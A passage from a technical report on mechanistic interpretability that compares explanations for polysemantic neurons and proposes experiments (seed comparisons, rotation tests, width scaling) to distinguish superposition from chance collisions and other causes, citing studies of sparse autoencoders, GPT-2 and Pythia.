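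It is hard to say how common such properties are in language models. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI suggests that the other neurons might represent many concepts, or single concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. The explanations may also have been poor. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among those GPT-4 was most confident in.

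However, we can't explain every mixed neuron by assuming that it detects some unknown property. Any neuron detects a single property if "whatever activates this neuron" counts as one. A proposed property has to predict how the neuron responds to new inputs, as the frequency contrast did for the artificial patterns. Nobody has proposed such a property for the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars.

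## Which tests can tell the causes apart?

Even when a neuron really does respond to unrelated features, its responses don't show why. *Incidental polysemanticity* ends by asking whether the trained network is enough to distinguish chance sharing from sharing forced by a shortage of neurons, or whether one also has to know what happened during training. A single neuron's final weights aren't enough, because a benign collision looks the same whether or not the layer has spare neurons. The evidence has to come from the rest of the layer, other training runs, or an experiment.

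This is what each cause predicts when it acts alone:

| Cause | More recoverable features than neurons? | Can a rotation give each feature its own neuron? | Sharing as width grows, with the features fixed | Same pairs in every random seed? | Do the sharing features occur together? | Training change that should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Yes | No | Ends at about one neuron per feature | Only if the data favour certain pairs | Usually rarely | A loss that makes dropping features cheaper |
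| Chance collisions | Not needed | No | Halves when width doubles | Almost never | Rarely | Removing the penalty late in training |
| Hidden noise | Not needed | No | Falls slowly | Almost never | Rarely | Removing the noise |
| Dropout | Not needed | Often | Falls once there is room for copies | No | No clear pattern | Less dropout |
| Rotated code | Not needed | Yes | Stays | No | No clear pattern | An activation function or penalty that favours the axes |
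| Poor local minimum | Not needed | Sometimes | May stay | No | Rarely | Different learning rate or starting biases |
| Task needs combinations | Not needed | Sometimes | Stays | Yes, roughly | The task uses them together | A different task |
| Correlated data or missing combinations | Not needed | Often | Stays if a weight or energy penalty remains | Yes | Often, or some combinations never occur | Data with every combination |
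| Wrong label for a single feature | Not needed | There is nothing to separate | Stays | Yes | Depends on the labels | None |

The last row is the easiest to check. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), the source of the earlier comparison between shared words and shared meanings, points out that previous work on both superposition and incidental polysemanticity had not examined whether a neuron's inputs simply contained the same word.

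### Counting features against width

Only superposition requires more recoverable features than neurons, so a reliable feature count that exceeds the number of neurons would establish it, but it is hard to decide what to count as a feature.

Whether a test detects superposition can depend on the decoder. When two sparse features share one dimension with opposite signs, the packing degree that Shi and colleagues define is 2 with a ReLU decoder. With linear decoders it is 0 at any reasonable tolerance, because they account for at most half of either feature's variance. A researcher who used only linear probes could therefore miss this kind of superposition.

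A decoder with no restrictions has the opposite fault: it counts too many features. Three on-or-off neurons have eight possible states, and those states have 2⁸ = 256 possible yes-or-no properties. A sufficiently flexible decoder can recover every one, but nobody would say that the three neurons represent 256 features. The count has to be limited to features that each contribute a direction to the activation vector.

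A property can be readable from a network that never learned it. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random networks with one hidden layer make every pairwise AND of their inputs approximately readable. With 1,000 inputs, that is 499,500 properties. Researchers can control for this by counting the readable properties in an untrained network of the same shape. They should also change the supposed features and check whether later layers respond, since a layer can carry information that later layers don't use.

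Counting features also can't show that a layer has enough neurons, because the search may have missed some features. And a count above the number of neurons explains why some neurons are shared, but not why each one is. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons can represent 1,100 features by putting two features on each of 100 neurons and one on each of the rest. If 500 neurons are polysemantic, most of that sharing needs another explanation.

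### Rotating the activations

A rotation doesn't change the angles between feature directions, so it can line features up with neurons only if their directions are already perpendicular. Trying to align them by rotation is therefore a good test for a rotated code.

Rotation can't separate a benign collision. If "dog" lies along a direction u and "aeroplane" lies along −u, then after any rotation R they lie along Ru and −Ru. Neuron k then has weight (Ru)ₖ for dogs and −(Ru)ₖ for aeroplanes, so whenever one is nonzero, the other is too. Turning the pair by 45 degrees makes two neurons respond to both features, where only one did before. Stretching or shearing the space doesn't help either, because every linear map sends opposite directions to opposite directions.

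A dictionary with nonnegative codes can do it. Such a dictionary rewrites each activation vector as a sum of learned directions with coefficients that can't fall below zero. With u and −u as its two directions, the sparsest code is

z₁ = ReLU(u·h), z₂ = ReLU(−u·h).

A dog gives the code (1, 0) and an aeroplane gives (0, 1), so each coefficient responds to one feature. The ReLU makes this possible by splitting a single axis into two halves.

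A sparse autoencoder with a ReLU has codes of this kind, but it may find only one of the two halves, as happened in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*.

The rotation test therefore distinguishes rotated codes from collisions and superposition, but it doesn't distinguish collisions from superposition. When the features have labels, researchers can estimate each feature's direction and measure the angles between them instead of searching for a rotation. Angles near 90 degrees mean that a rotation exists, while a pair near 180 degrees may be a collision. To tell whether that pair was avoidable, researchers need to check whether the layer has spare dimensions.

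### Adding neurons

Superposition, chance collisions and rotated codes respond differently to width. If progressively wider layers are trained on 256 features, superposition is no longer necessary at 256 neurons, although training may still produce overlapping directions beyond that point. Chance collisions continue well past 256 neurons, and their number halves each time the width doubles. There is no reason to expect a rotated code to become less polysemantic with width, since spreading a feature over 1,000 neurons is as easy as spreading it over 100.

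This works in a toy model because the experimenter fixes the number of features, but a wider language model may learn more of them. If the number of features is always half the number of neurons, the collision formula gives m/16 shared neurons, or 6.25% of the layer at every width. A layer that always learns twice as many features as it has neurons would also show a constant share, so a flat curve would not distinguish the two cases.

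One way around this is to track the same labelled features across all the network widths and check whether they stop sharing neurons. Unlabelled features still compete for neurons, so this works best on a task small enough to label nearly every feature the network needs.

### Comparing random seeds

Retraining the same network from different starting weights is a more informative test. If chance determined which features share a neuron, the new run should produce different pairs.

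With 256 features there are 256 × 255/2 = 32,640 pairs. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, each has a chance of 1/2,048 of a benign collision, which gives about 16 shared pairs per run. The chance that a particular pair collides in two independent runs is 1/2,048², so the expected number of pairs common to both is

32,640/2,048² ≈ 0.008.

We would expect only one repeated pair in about 128 comparisons between two runs. If the data determined the pairs, all 16 would reappear each time.

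| Neurons | Shared pairs per run | Pairs common to two runs, if chance decides | Pairs common to two runs, if the data decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 0.12 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0.008 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.0005 | 4 |

The test is strong even in the narrowest layer, where half of the features share a neuron, and it needs few runs. Ten runs of the 1,024-neuron network form 45 pairs, with an expected total of 0.35 repeats. Three or more repeats would occur by chance in about one such experiment in 180.

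Repeats are much weaker evidence when sharing is common. If the two runs have s₁ and s₂ shared pairs out of N possible pairs, chance produces about s₁s₂/N repeats. For example, if half of all pairs in a layer share at least one neuron in each run, about a quarter of all pairs will do so in both runs by chance. A test has to compare the number of repeats with this baseline.

Pairs of features that recur across seeds point to the data, the task or a mistaken label. A lack of recurring pairs is harder to interpret, because superposition can also produce arbitrary pairs. A network that has to put two of its features together may have no reason to prefer one pair to another. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features with the same frequency and importance are interchangeable. The seed test therefore can't separate superposition among such features from chance collisions.

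The calculation also assumes that a neuron's starting weights for two features are independent, which may not hold in deeper networks. If two features produce related patterns in the layer below, a neuron that happens to respond strongly to one will tend to respond strongly to the other, in every run. Some pairs would then recur more often than the calculated 1/2,048, even though the neuron was still determined by chance. Measuring the responses of many untrained networks would give a better baseline.

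If the starting weights are still available, one can test the chance explanation more directly by checking whether both features had one of their largest starting weights on the neuron they ended up sharing, as they should have. One can also change those weights and retrain. In the earlier example with three neurons, "aeroplane" started with −0.6 on neuron 1, where it collided with "dog", and 0.3 on neuron 2. Swapping those two numbers before training should send "aeroplane" to neuron 2 and leave every neuron monosemantic, with the same data, width and penalty. No other cause in the table predicts that such a small change would have such a specific effect.

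### Looking for the shared pairs in the data

Correlated features should share neurons more often than random pairs do. Collisions and superposition should instead mostly involve features that seldom occur together, because sharing a neuron raises the loss more when both features are often present. Initialization doesn't depend on co-occurrence, so surviving collisions should look like a random sample of the pairs that occur together rarely enough to survive. In superposition, a network that is short of neurons can lower its loss by sharing them between the features that interfere least, so its shared pairs may occur together even less often.

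That difference would be hard to measure. If two independent features each appear in one input in 1,000, they appear together once in a million. Among a million inputs, there is a 37% chance of never seeing them together. It takes about three million inputs to reduce that chance to 5%, so that never seeing a pair together shows with some confidence that it occurs less often than chance. Pooling the 16 shared pairs from a run helps, as long as they are compared with random pairs of equally common features, because nearly every unrelated pair also almost never occurs together.

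Finding the features with a sparse autoencoder also calls for caution, because the autoencoder may merge the pairs that a co-occurrence test needs to find, even if the network keeps them on separate neurons. Suppose that two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that, of the inputs containing either, 80% contain both, 10% only the first and 10% only the second. If the autoencoder may use only one unit per input, separate units leave an average squared error of 0.8. Replacing the second unit with one for "both together" reduces the error to 0.1 or less. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* proves a general version of this. Under its assumptions, the number of active units and the reconstruction error of a fully monosemantic autoencoder add up to the average number of concepts present, but mixed units can make this sum smaller.

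### Changing the training

Penalties are the most useful thing to change, but the timing matters because an L1 penalty also helps to align features with neurons. It is better to let the collisions form first, then remove the penalty, continue training, and measure the angle between the two feature directions. If the features sometimes occur together and the layer has room, the angle should fall from 180 degrees towards 90. If the layer is full, the pair can't separate without crowding another feature.

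Hidden noise and dropout allow similar experiments. If noise is the only reason two features share a neuron, removing it should separate them. Reducing dropout should reduce the number of neurons that carry each feature, which may or may not make those neurons less polysemantic. Replacing Adam with an optimizer that doesn't depend on the axes tests alignment, because the change should mainly affect whether feature directions line up with neurons. There is no particular reason for it to change how many features the layer can represent.

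None of these changes perfectly isolates one cause, because a stronger penalty or more noise can also make a network represent fewer features, which reduces the sharing of neurons under almost any explanation. The networks compared need to reach about the same loss and represent about the same features, and they should differ in only one setting.

Lecomte and colleagues propose a procedure that intervenes on a single neuron instead. It duplicates a shared neuron, adds a little noise to the copies and continues training. If the features still share a neuron afterward, the other copy is idle and the procedure can be repeated. If each attempt works half the time, as it should in the toy model, there is about a one in eight chance that the features still share a neuron after three attempts.

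Copying a neuron is a reasonable way to remove polysemanticity, but it is a flawed test of the cause because it also makes the layer wider. A network that is short of neurons might use the extra one to separate the same two features, so success doesn't show whether a shortage of neurons caused the polysemanticity.

The researcher could fix this by overwriting a neuron that appears to be idle instead of adding one, which keeps the width the same. They could also skip the noise and give "dog" to one copy and "aeroplane" to the other. If the separation lasts and the loss is no higher after further training, the layer didn't need to put both features on one neuron. In a layer without idle neurons, the copy has to replace a neuron that is in use. The loss should then rise, or the displaced features should turn up on other neurons and make those more mixed.

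### Why sparse autoencoders don't decide the matter

Much of the evidence for superposition in language models comes from sparse autoencoders. They find directions that are easier to interpret than neurons, and they usually find far more directions than there are neurons. Superposition predicts both observations, but either could occur without it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even when there is no superposition. For example, in a rotated code, or in a layer with spare neurons and a few benign collisions, an autoencoder that found the feature directions would be much easier to read than the neurons.

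The number of directions is even weaker evidence, because the researcher chooses it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used the common setting of 32 units per dimension of the layer. The layer they studied in the language model Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the autoencoder had 73,728 units before training began. An autoencoder with so many units can split one feature into several. It might represent "dog" with separate units for dogs in news reports, dogs in fiction and dogs at the start of a sentence, so counting units would overstate the number of features.

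Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found the right features. They began with artificial data in which superposition was certain. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, made about 20 features active at a time, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 units and the correct sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the feature's direction.

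When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. One of them found only three. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active units for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So an autoencoder can explain most of a layer's variance and still miss most of its features.

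For real models, where nobody knows the true features, they trained autoencoders with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. In one version, the directions never moved. In another, called soft-frozen, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A third fixed the encoder, which determines when each unit is active. They trained every version on 500 million tokens of text.

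The constrained autoencoders scored close to the fully trained ones. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a known concept from individual units, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone. To test interpretability, one language model described each unit and another used the description to predict which passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the constrained autoencoders and 90% for the fully trained ones.

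This is a serious problem for anyone who treats such scores as proof that the directions are the network's own features. But the soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound, because they can move a long way towards real features. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

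The fully frozen directions are a stricter control, and their results are more mixed. At one sparsity level, they matched the trained autoencoder at detecting concepts (both scored 0.70). They did clearly worse at explaining variance (0.58 against 0.85) and at editing facts (0.57–0.62 against 0.72–0.74), so training the directions seems to matter for some purposes. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

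It is also unclear which other score would be better. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* derives conditions that any valid measure of an autoencoder's polysemanticity should meet, and finds that no widely used measure clearly meets them. Scores based on descriptions by language models did worse than much simpler ones. Until a method can recover nearly all the features in artificial data and no others, its feature count isn't reliable enough to compare with a layer's width.

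### A dispute about 50 neurons

Three papers on one small network show how easily researchers can mistake something else for superposition, and which controls can correct the mistake. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three, so the series is more a group of researchers checking an earlier result than a dispute between rival groups.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 hidden ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. An obvious solution is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. Each input is uniform between −1 and 1 when it is active, so ignoring it costs an average squared error of

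½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6,

and the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network did better than this. Braun and colleagues took that as a sign that it was computing more functions than it had neurons, which would require the functions to share neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. The original network wrote its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Random directions are not quite perpendicular, so the inputs leaked into one another on the way. The residual connection delivered (I − M)x instead of x, where M contains the small accidental overlaps. Since the target was ReLU(x) + x, the neurons had to supply the difference:

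ReLU(x) + x − (I − M)x = ReLU(x) + Mx.

The network's task therefore included an unintended linear mixture of the inputs, Mx. To test whether this mattered, Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them choose M. With M at zero, the loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. As they made the entries of a random M larger, the loss fell until the entries reached a typical size of about 0.03, which is also about the size of the accidental overlaps between random directions in 1,000 dimensions.

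They considered whether the mixing only helped training find a good solution, which would then work without it. But when they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean targets, its loss immediately returned to the level of the obvious solution. The neurons' weights also lay mostly within the 50 directions that M amplifies most. This is convincing evidence that the advantage depended on M, although Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the mechanism. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars.

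In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and the mixing. With the usual squared error, the network again learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. When they averaged the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all of them about equally well.

The reason is that sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones. About two inputs are active at a time, so a shared code leaks a little into about 98 outputs that should be zero. If each leak is 0.1, their squares add up to 0.98, about the same as a single error of 1. Their fourth powers add up to only 0.0098, about a hundredth of the loss from the single error. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, produced the shared solution.

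This time the comparison was much less ambiguous. The obvious solution had 28 times the trained network's loss. Bhagat and colleagues had found that networks trained on denser data add a constant to the outputs of the ignored inputs, but adding one to the obvious solution only reduced its loss to 26 times the trained network's.

They also found that each input switches on a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and that each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether these sets identify the inputs, they moved the activations that one input produced onto another input's neurons. For every pair of inputs with sets of equal size, the strongest output was then the second input's. Finally, they built networks by hand with the same kind of code. The hand-built networks that used the trained network's sets came within 13% of its loss with only three adjustable numbers. Newly designed sets worked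 just as well if they overlapped as little as possible, so the particular sets that training found don't seem to matter much.

That makes it a good example of neurons that are polysemantic because the layer has more things to compute than neurons. A clean target, a strong baseline, an intervention and a reconstruction by hand all support this explanation, although the outputs are somewhat too small and some details of the weights remain unexplained.

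The squared-error network is just as informative about the causes of polysemanticity. It also had 100 inputs and only 50 neurons, but it dropped half of the inputs and used a separate neuron for each of the rest.

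## What do trained networks show so far?

According to the 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. They mention a 2024 review in which Bereska and Gavves weighed three explanations: a rotated code, redundancy against noise, and superposition. Bereska and Gavves adopted superposition only as a working hypothesis.

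The survey also says that Lecomte and colleagues observed incidental polysemanticity "in trained models", which probably means trained toy models. The experiments in *Incidental polysemanticity* used a small autoencoder with artificial features, so they don't show that chance collisions occur in a language model or an image classifier.

### How many neurons recur across random seeds?

If the data or the task determined what each neuron responds to, networks trained from different starting weights should develop much the same neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random seed. They compared the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four copies and averaged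 the four correlations. They then subtracted the average best correlation with randomly rotated versions of the other copies' layers, which is the match to expect if the neurons' own axes had no special meaning.

The difference was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

The neurons that did recur usually had clear meanings. Some responded to a particular letter, one to a comma in the previous token, and another to medical text. The recurring neurons also tended to have strongly negative biases and to activate rarely, like the monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks.

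These results weaken any explanation in which the data or the task determines a neuron's entire mixture of features. They also make it unlikely that most neurons each detect a single property that nobody has named yet, because such detectors should recur too.

But the test is strict for mixed neurons. Suppose a neuron responds equally to two features, A and B, and its best match in another copy responds equally to A and C. If the features are independent and have the same variance, the correlation between the two neurons is ½. Subtracting the baseline takes it below the threshold. Some pairs of features could therefore share neurons in every copy without these neurons counting as recurring.

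The distribution of activations gives a further clue. Before the activation function, the values of neurons that did not recur usually looked Gaussian, with a skew of about 0 and an excess kurtosis of about 0. A neuron with only two rare features would look very different. If each feature is on or off independently, and on in 1% of inputs, the excess kurtosis of a neuron that gives k features weights of equal size is about 95/k, whatever the signs of the weights:

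| Features on the neuron | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 48 |
| 20 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 0.5 |

The typical GPT-2 neuron probably responds to hundreds of features, or to properties that vary on almost every input. The collisions in the model of Lecomte and colleagues don't fit this pattern, because they put at most two features on a neuron. The pattern is consistent with a rotated code, and also with superposition if the network spreads each feature over many neurons.

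### Overlaps that two models share

Features can overlap in the same way in two networks even if the neurons don't match. In the example of three directions in a plane from the start of this report, the horizontal neuron gives the features weights of 1, −½ and −½. If we rotate all three directions by 90 degrees, the weights become 0, −√3/2 and √3/2. Every pair of features still has an inner product of −½, but the neuron's activations in the two versions are uncorrelated if the features are independent and equally variable.

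Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, compared overlaps of this kind in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, two language models with different architectures and training data. They used existing sparse autoencoders with 32,768 units for each part of each layer. GPT-4o-mini described what activated each unit, and a text-embedding model measured how similar the descriptions were. Gong and colleagues then looked for pairs of units that had unrelated descriptions but whose directions had a cosine above 0.4. They kept the pairs that had a counterpart with similar descriptions in the other model.

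This gave 459,229 pairs. In one pair, the first unit responded to "New Guinea" and the second to file formats and compression. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for less obvious connections, such as a shared theme. For 72.3% of the pairs, neither model found one.

Some of the connections they did find were between words rather than ideas. A unit for playing cards overlapped with one for people who wrote economic studies, and GPT-5-mini's explanation was that one of them is named Card. In another pair, a unit for the letters "acher" overlapped with one for researchers who study the minimum wage, including one named Wascher. These overlaps may come from shared spelling, like those of the "bank" neurons.

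The two language models also differed on what counts as a connection. DeepSeek-V3 labeled 9.5% of the pairs as connected, and GPT-5-mini labeled 26.8%. A more careful test matched each of 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs with a weakly overlapping pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. GPT-5-mini picked the strongly overlapping pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. At least some of these "unrelated" features are therefore related in ways that their short descriptions don't capture.

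### Does this rule out chance?

Chance at initialization poorly explains overlaps that recur in both GPT-2 and Pythia, because the two models' starting weights are unrelated. Something the models share must produce the overlaps, and the most obvious candidate is the statistics of English text. Gong and colleagues conclude that their results challenge theories in which polysemanticity is an incidental product of training.

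That conclusion is reasonable for the pairs that recur, but it doesn't explain how the others arose. The number of recurring pairs is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because a set of 32,768 units contains about 537 million pairs, so a loose comparison of descriptions will find some counterparts by chance.

The pairs may also come from relatively few units. Gong and colleagues found that only a small number of units overlapped strongly with others, but a group of just 1,000 units that all overlap one another contains 499,500 pairs. One large component shared by all the units in such a group, perhaps along an outlier coordinate of the kind that Adam produces, could explain hundreds of thousands of pairs.

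Gong and colleagues looked only for cosines above 0.4, so they also couldn't find the benign collisions that Lecomte and colleagues described, which have cosines close to −1. Their results count against the general idea that chance decides which features overlap, but they don't test Lecomte and colleagues' mechanism.

### Does it point to superposition?

Gong and colleagues summarize the result on a conference slide by saying that superposition in language models is "NOT random". But a high cosine shows only overlap, so they are assuming superposition rather than testing for it.

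Correlated data could produce the same overlaps in a layer with spare capacity. Gong and colleagues suggest an example, in which a unit for "Beethoven" overlapped with one for expressions of frustration. Both language models rated the two as unrelated, but texts about Beethoven often discuss his deafness, so the two may occur together more often than expected.

Networks in superposition can also share overlaps, as long as the data favour particular arrangements. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Stevinson and colleagues (2026) on small networks with more classes than dimensions. The experiments used adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input designed to make a network give the wrong answer. When the data allowed many arrangements of the class directions, attacks designed for one network worked on another, independently trained network only 5% of the time. When correlations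 in the inputs forced the networks into similar arrangements, the success rate rose to 98%.

So recurring overlaps suggest that the data help to decide which features overlap, whether or not the layer is short of dimensions.

### How far do the overlaps carry over to larger models?

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the overlaps affect what a model writes. When they pushed a small model's activations along one unit's direction, words associated with an overlapping unit became more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. This is expected whatever caused the overlap, because if two directions have a cosine of 0.5, pushing the activations along one also moves them half as far along the other.

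The evidence about larger models is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Gong and colleagues took words that strongly activated the overlapping units in the small models and placed them before unfinished sentences. They then measured how often a word of the target type, such as a place name, entered a larger model's top 30 predictions. This table gives the change in percentage points compared with words from a random set:

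| Target type | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | +2.5 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Numbers | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Science | +2.1 | +0.3 | +6.0 |
| People | +2.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Animals | +1.9 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Emotions | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5 |
| Colours | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Times | −0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

The average change is 1.5 points. Fifteen of the 24 changes are statistically significant increases, far more than chance would produce, but the effects are small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate for locations was 18.2% with random words, 20.8% with words from the overlapping units, and 33.8% with words linked to locations themselves. According to Gong and colleagues, the first three types in the table generalize well and the other five do not.

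The method also gave mixed results in the two small models where the overlaps were found. In 7 of 16 cases, words from the most strongly overlapping units did worse than random ones.

Steering the larger models' activations directly had much stronger effects, with a success rate above 95% for several types of word. But Gong and colleagues adjusted the strength of each intervention to get the best result, and they calculated the steering directions from the larger models' own gradients. In the small models, this gradient method worked about equally well whether two units overlapped strongly or weakly, so its success in the larger models is little evidence that they contain the same overlaps.

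### Are there more features than dimensions?

The same autoencoders provide a simple argument for superposition. Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512 dimensions, and the autoencoder trained on it has 32,768 units, or 64 per dimension. Even if only 1.6% of those units were distinct features, the layer would have more features than dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the figure is 2.3%.

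This threshold seems easy to meet, so superposition in the residual stream is quite plausible. But nobody has shown that even a few per cent of the units are distinct features that the network uses.

A unit can also be hard to interpret as a feature at all. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* describes a unit in a GPT-2 autoencoder with the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The unit was active on 47.5% of inputs and responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick".

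A language model's output layer avoids this problem, because we know what it has to distinguish. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and gives each one a direction in a space of 768 dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. If we treat each token as a feature, and the model can predict nearly all of them in suitable contexts, the output layer represents far more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

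Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that connects this overlap to performance. If features are unit vectors pointing in random directions in m dimensions, the squared inner product of any two averages 1/m. Reading one feature then picks up squared interference proportional to 1/m from each of the others. Liu and colleagues therefore argued that a model's loss should fall as 1/m when most of its error comes from interference, and they found this pattern in their toy model.

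They then compared openly available language models of different widths. The part of the loss that depends on width fell roughly as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Doubling the width would therefore reduce that part to about 53% of its previous value, compared with 50% if the exponent were exactly 1.

The prediction also depends on how steeply feature frequency falls with rank. In the toy model, if frequency falls as 1/rank^α and α is large enough, the exponent approaches 2(α − 1) instead of 1. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies in real text fall roughly as 1/rank, which is within the range where they expected an exponent near 1.

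This is some of the best evidence that overlap matters in real language models, but a similar exponent doesn't prove that interference caused the loss to fall. Liu and colleagues also measured overlap only in the output layer, where a large vocabulary forces many directions into a small space. A hidden layer doesn't have to represent every token separately, and Shi and colleagues note that the analysis did not cover the intermediate layers.

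Experiments on trained image models have a similar limit. Stevinson and colleagues compared adversarial attacks on vision transformers with the overlap between the models' class directions. The attacks matched the overlap more closely when the layer before the output was narrower, as one would expect if crowding made the models vulnerable. But they defined features by the output classes, so they did not test whether crowding explains mixed neurons in earlier layers.

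### When do the mixtures form?

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison across seeds at three points in the training of five GPT-2 Small models. They used a slightly different procedure, which compared the models two at a time. The table shows the percentage of recurring neurons for three thresholds:

| Threshold | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
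|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Recurring neurons are a minority at all three thresholds, though their share depends heavily on which one is used. Most of the increase came before 200,000 steps, and over 80% of the neurons that recurred at one measurement still recurred at the next. Further training evidently turns few of the other neurons into ones that every copy shares. This fits the idea that networks settle early into different solutions and stay there. But the first measurement came a quarter of the way through training, too late to show how the differences began.

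Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the recurring neurons changed the models' predictions far more than switching off all the others. This is surprising because the others make up about 94% of the neurons. The result would need an independent check before anyone concluded that mixed neurons hardly matter.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) followed features instead of neurons in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They found that most features begin to form around one particular point in training, while more complex ones appear later. This matters for explanations based on chance, because a neuron's weights may have changed a great deal by the time a feature starts to form. The random initial weights may therefore be a poor guide to where the feature ends up.

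A study of polysemanticity itself during training would be more useful. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* cites one, *From tokens to semantics*, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues. The citation is difficult to trace and may be wrong, since the paper's reference list also gives the wrong co-authors for *Incidental polysemanticity*.

### Comparing models and training methods

Pythia-160M is only slightly larger than GPT-2 Small, but its share of recurring neurons is less than a third of GPT-2 Small's. Size alone can't explain that, so the training data, training method or architectural details must matter. The two models differ in all three, so this comparison can't show which.

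*DPMI* (2026) introduces a polysemanticity score for individual neurons and applies it to six architectures. Language models scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than vision models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random neuron from a language model would score higher than one from a vision model about 71% of the time. Language may have more rare features, which would favour superposition, but it also has words with several meanings, which can make a neuron look polysemantic when it isn't. The score is not very precise outside toy data. In a network trained on modular arithmetic, its correlation with an independent measure of polysemanticity was only 0.26.

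Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, say that monosemantic neurons become rarer as models grow. This trend can't separate superposition from the other causes. Larger models have more room, which should make monosemantic neurons more common if the features stayed the same, but larger models probably also learn more features. Wang and colleagues build on a method that suppresses monosemantic neurons in models such as BERT to improve their performance. If the method works, mixed neurons are probably useful rather than accidental, but the benefit could come from saving space, resisting noise or combining inputs.

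Experiments that change one part of training are more informative, and the comparisons across seeds are the clearest example in real language models. These comparisons show that the starting weights, or other random parts of training, strongly affect what individual neurons respond to, but not whether different starting weights change how many neurons are polysemantic.

The earlier experiments on optimizers, noise and dropout don't fill this gap either, because none of them measured how many features each hidden neuron responds to.

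The SoLU experiment comes closest to a direct test, because people rated individual neurons. Its results suggest that at least some of the mixing in the standard models could have been avoided without making them wider, although features may still have shared neurons at lower activations.
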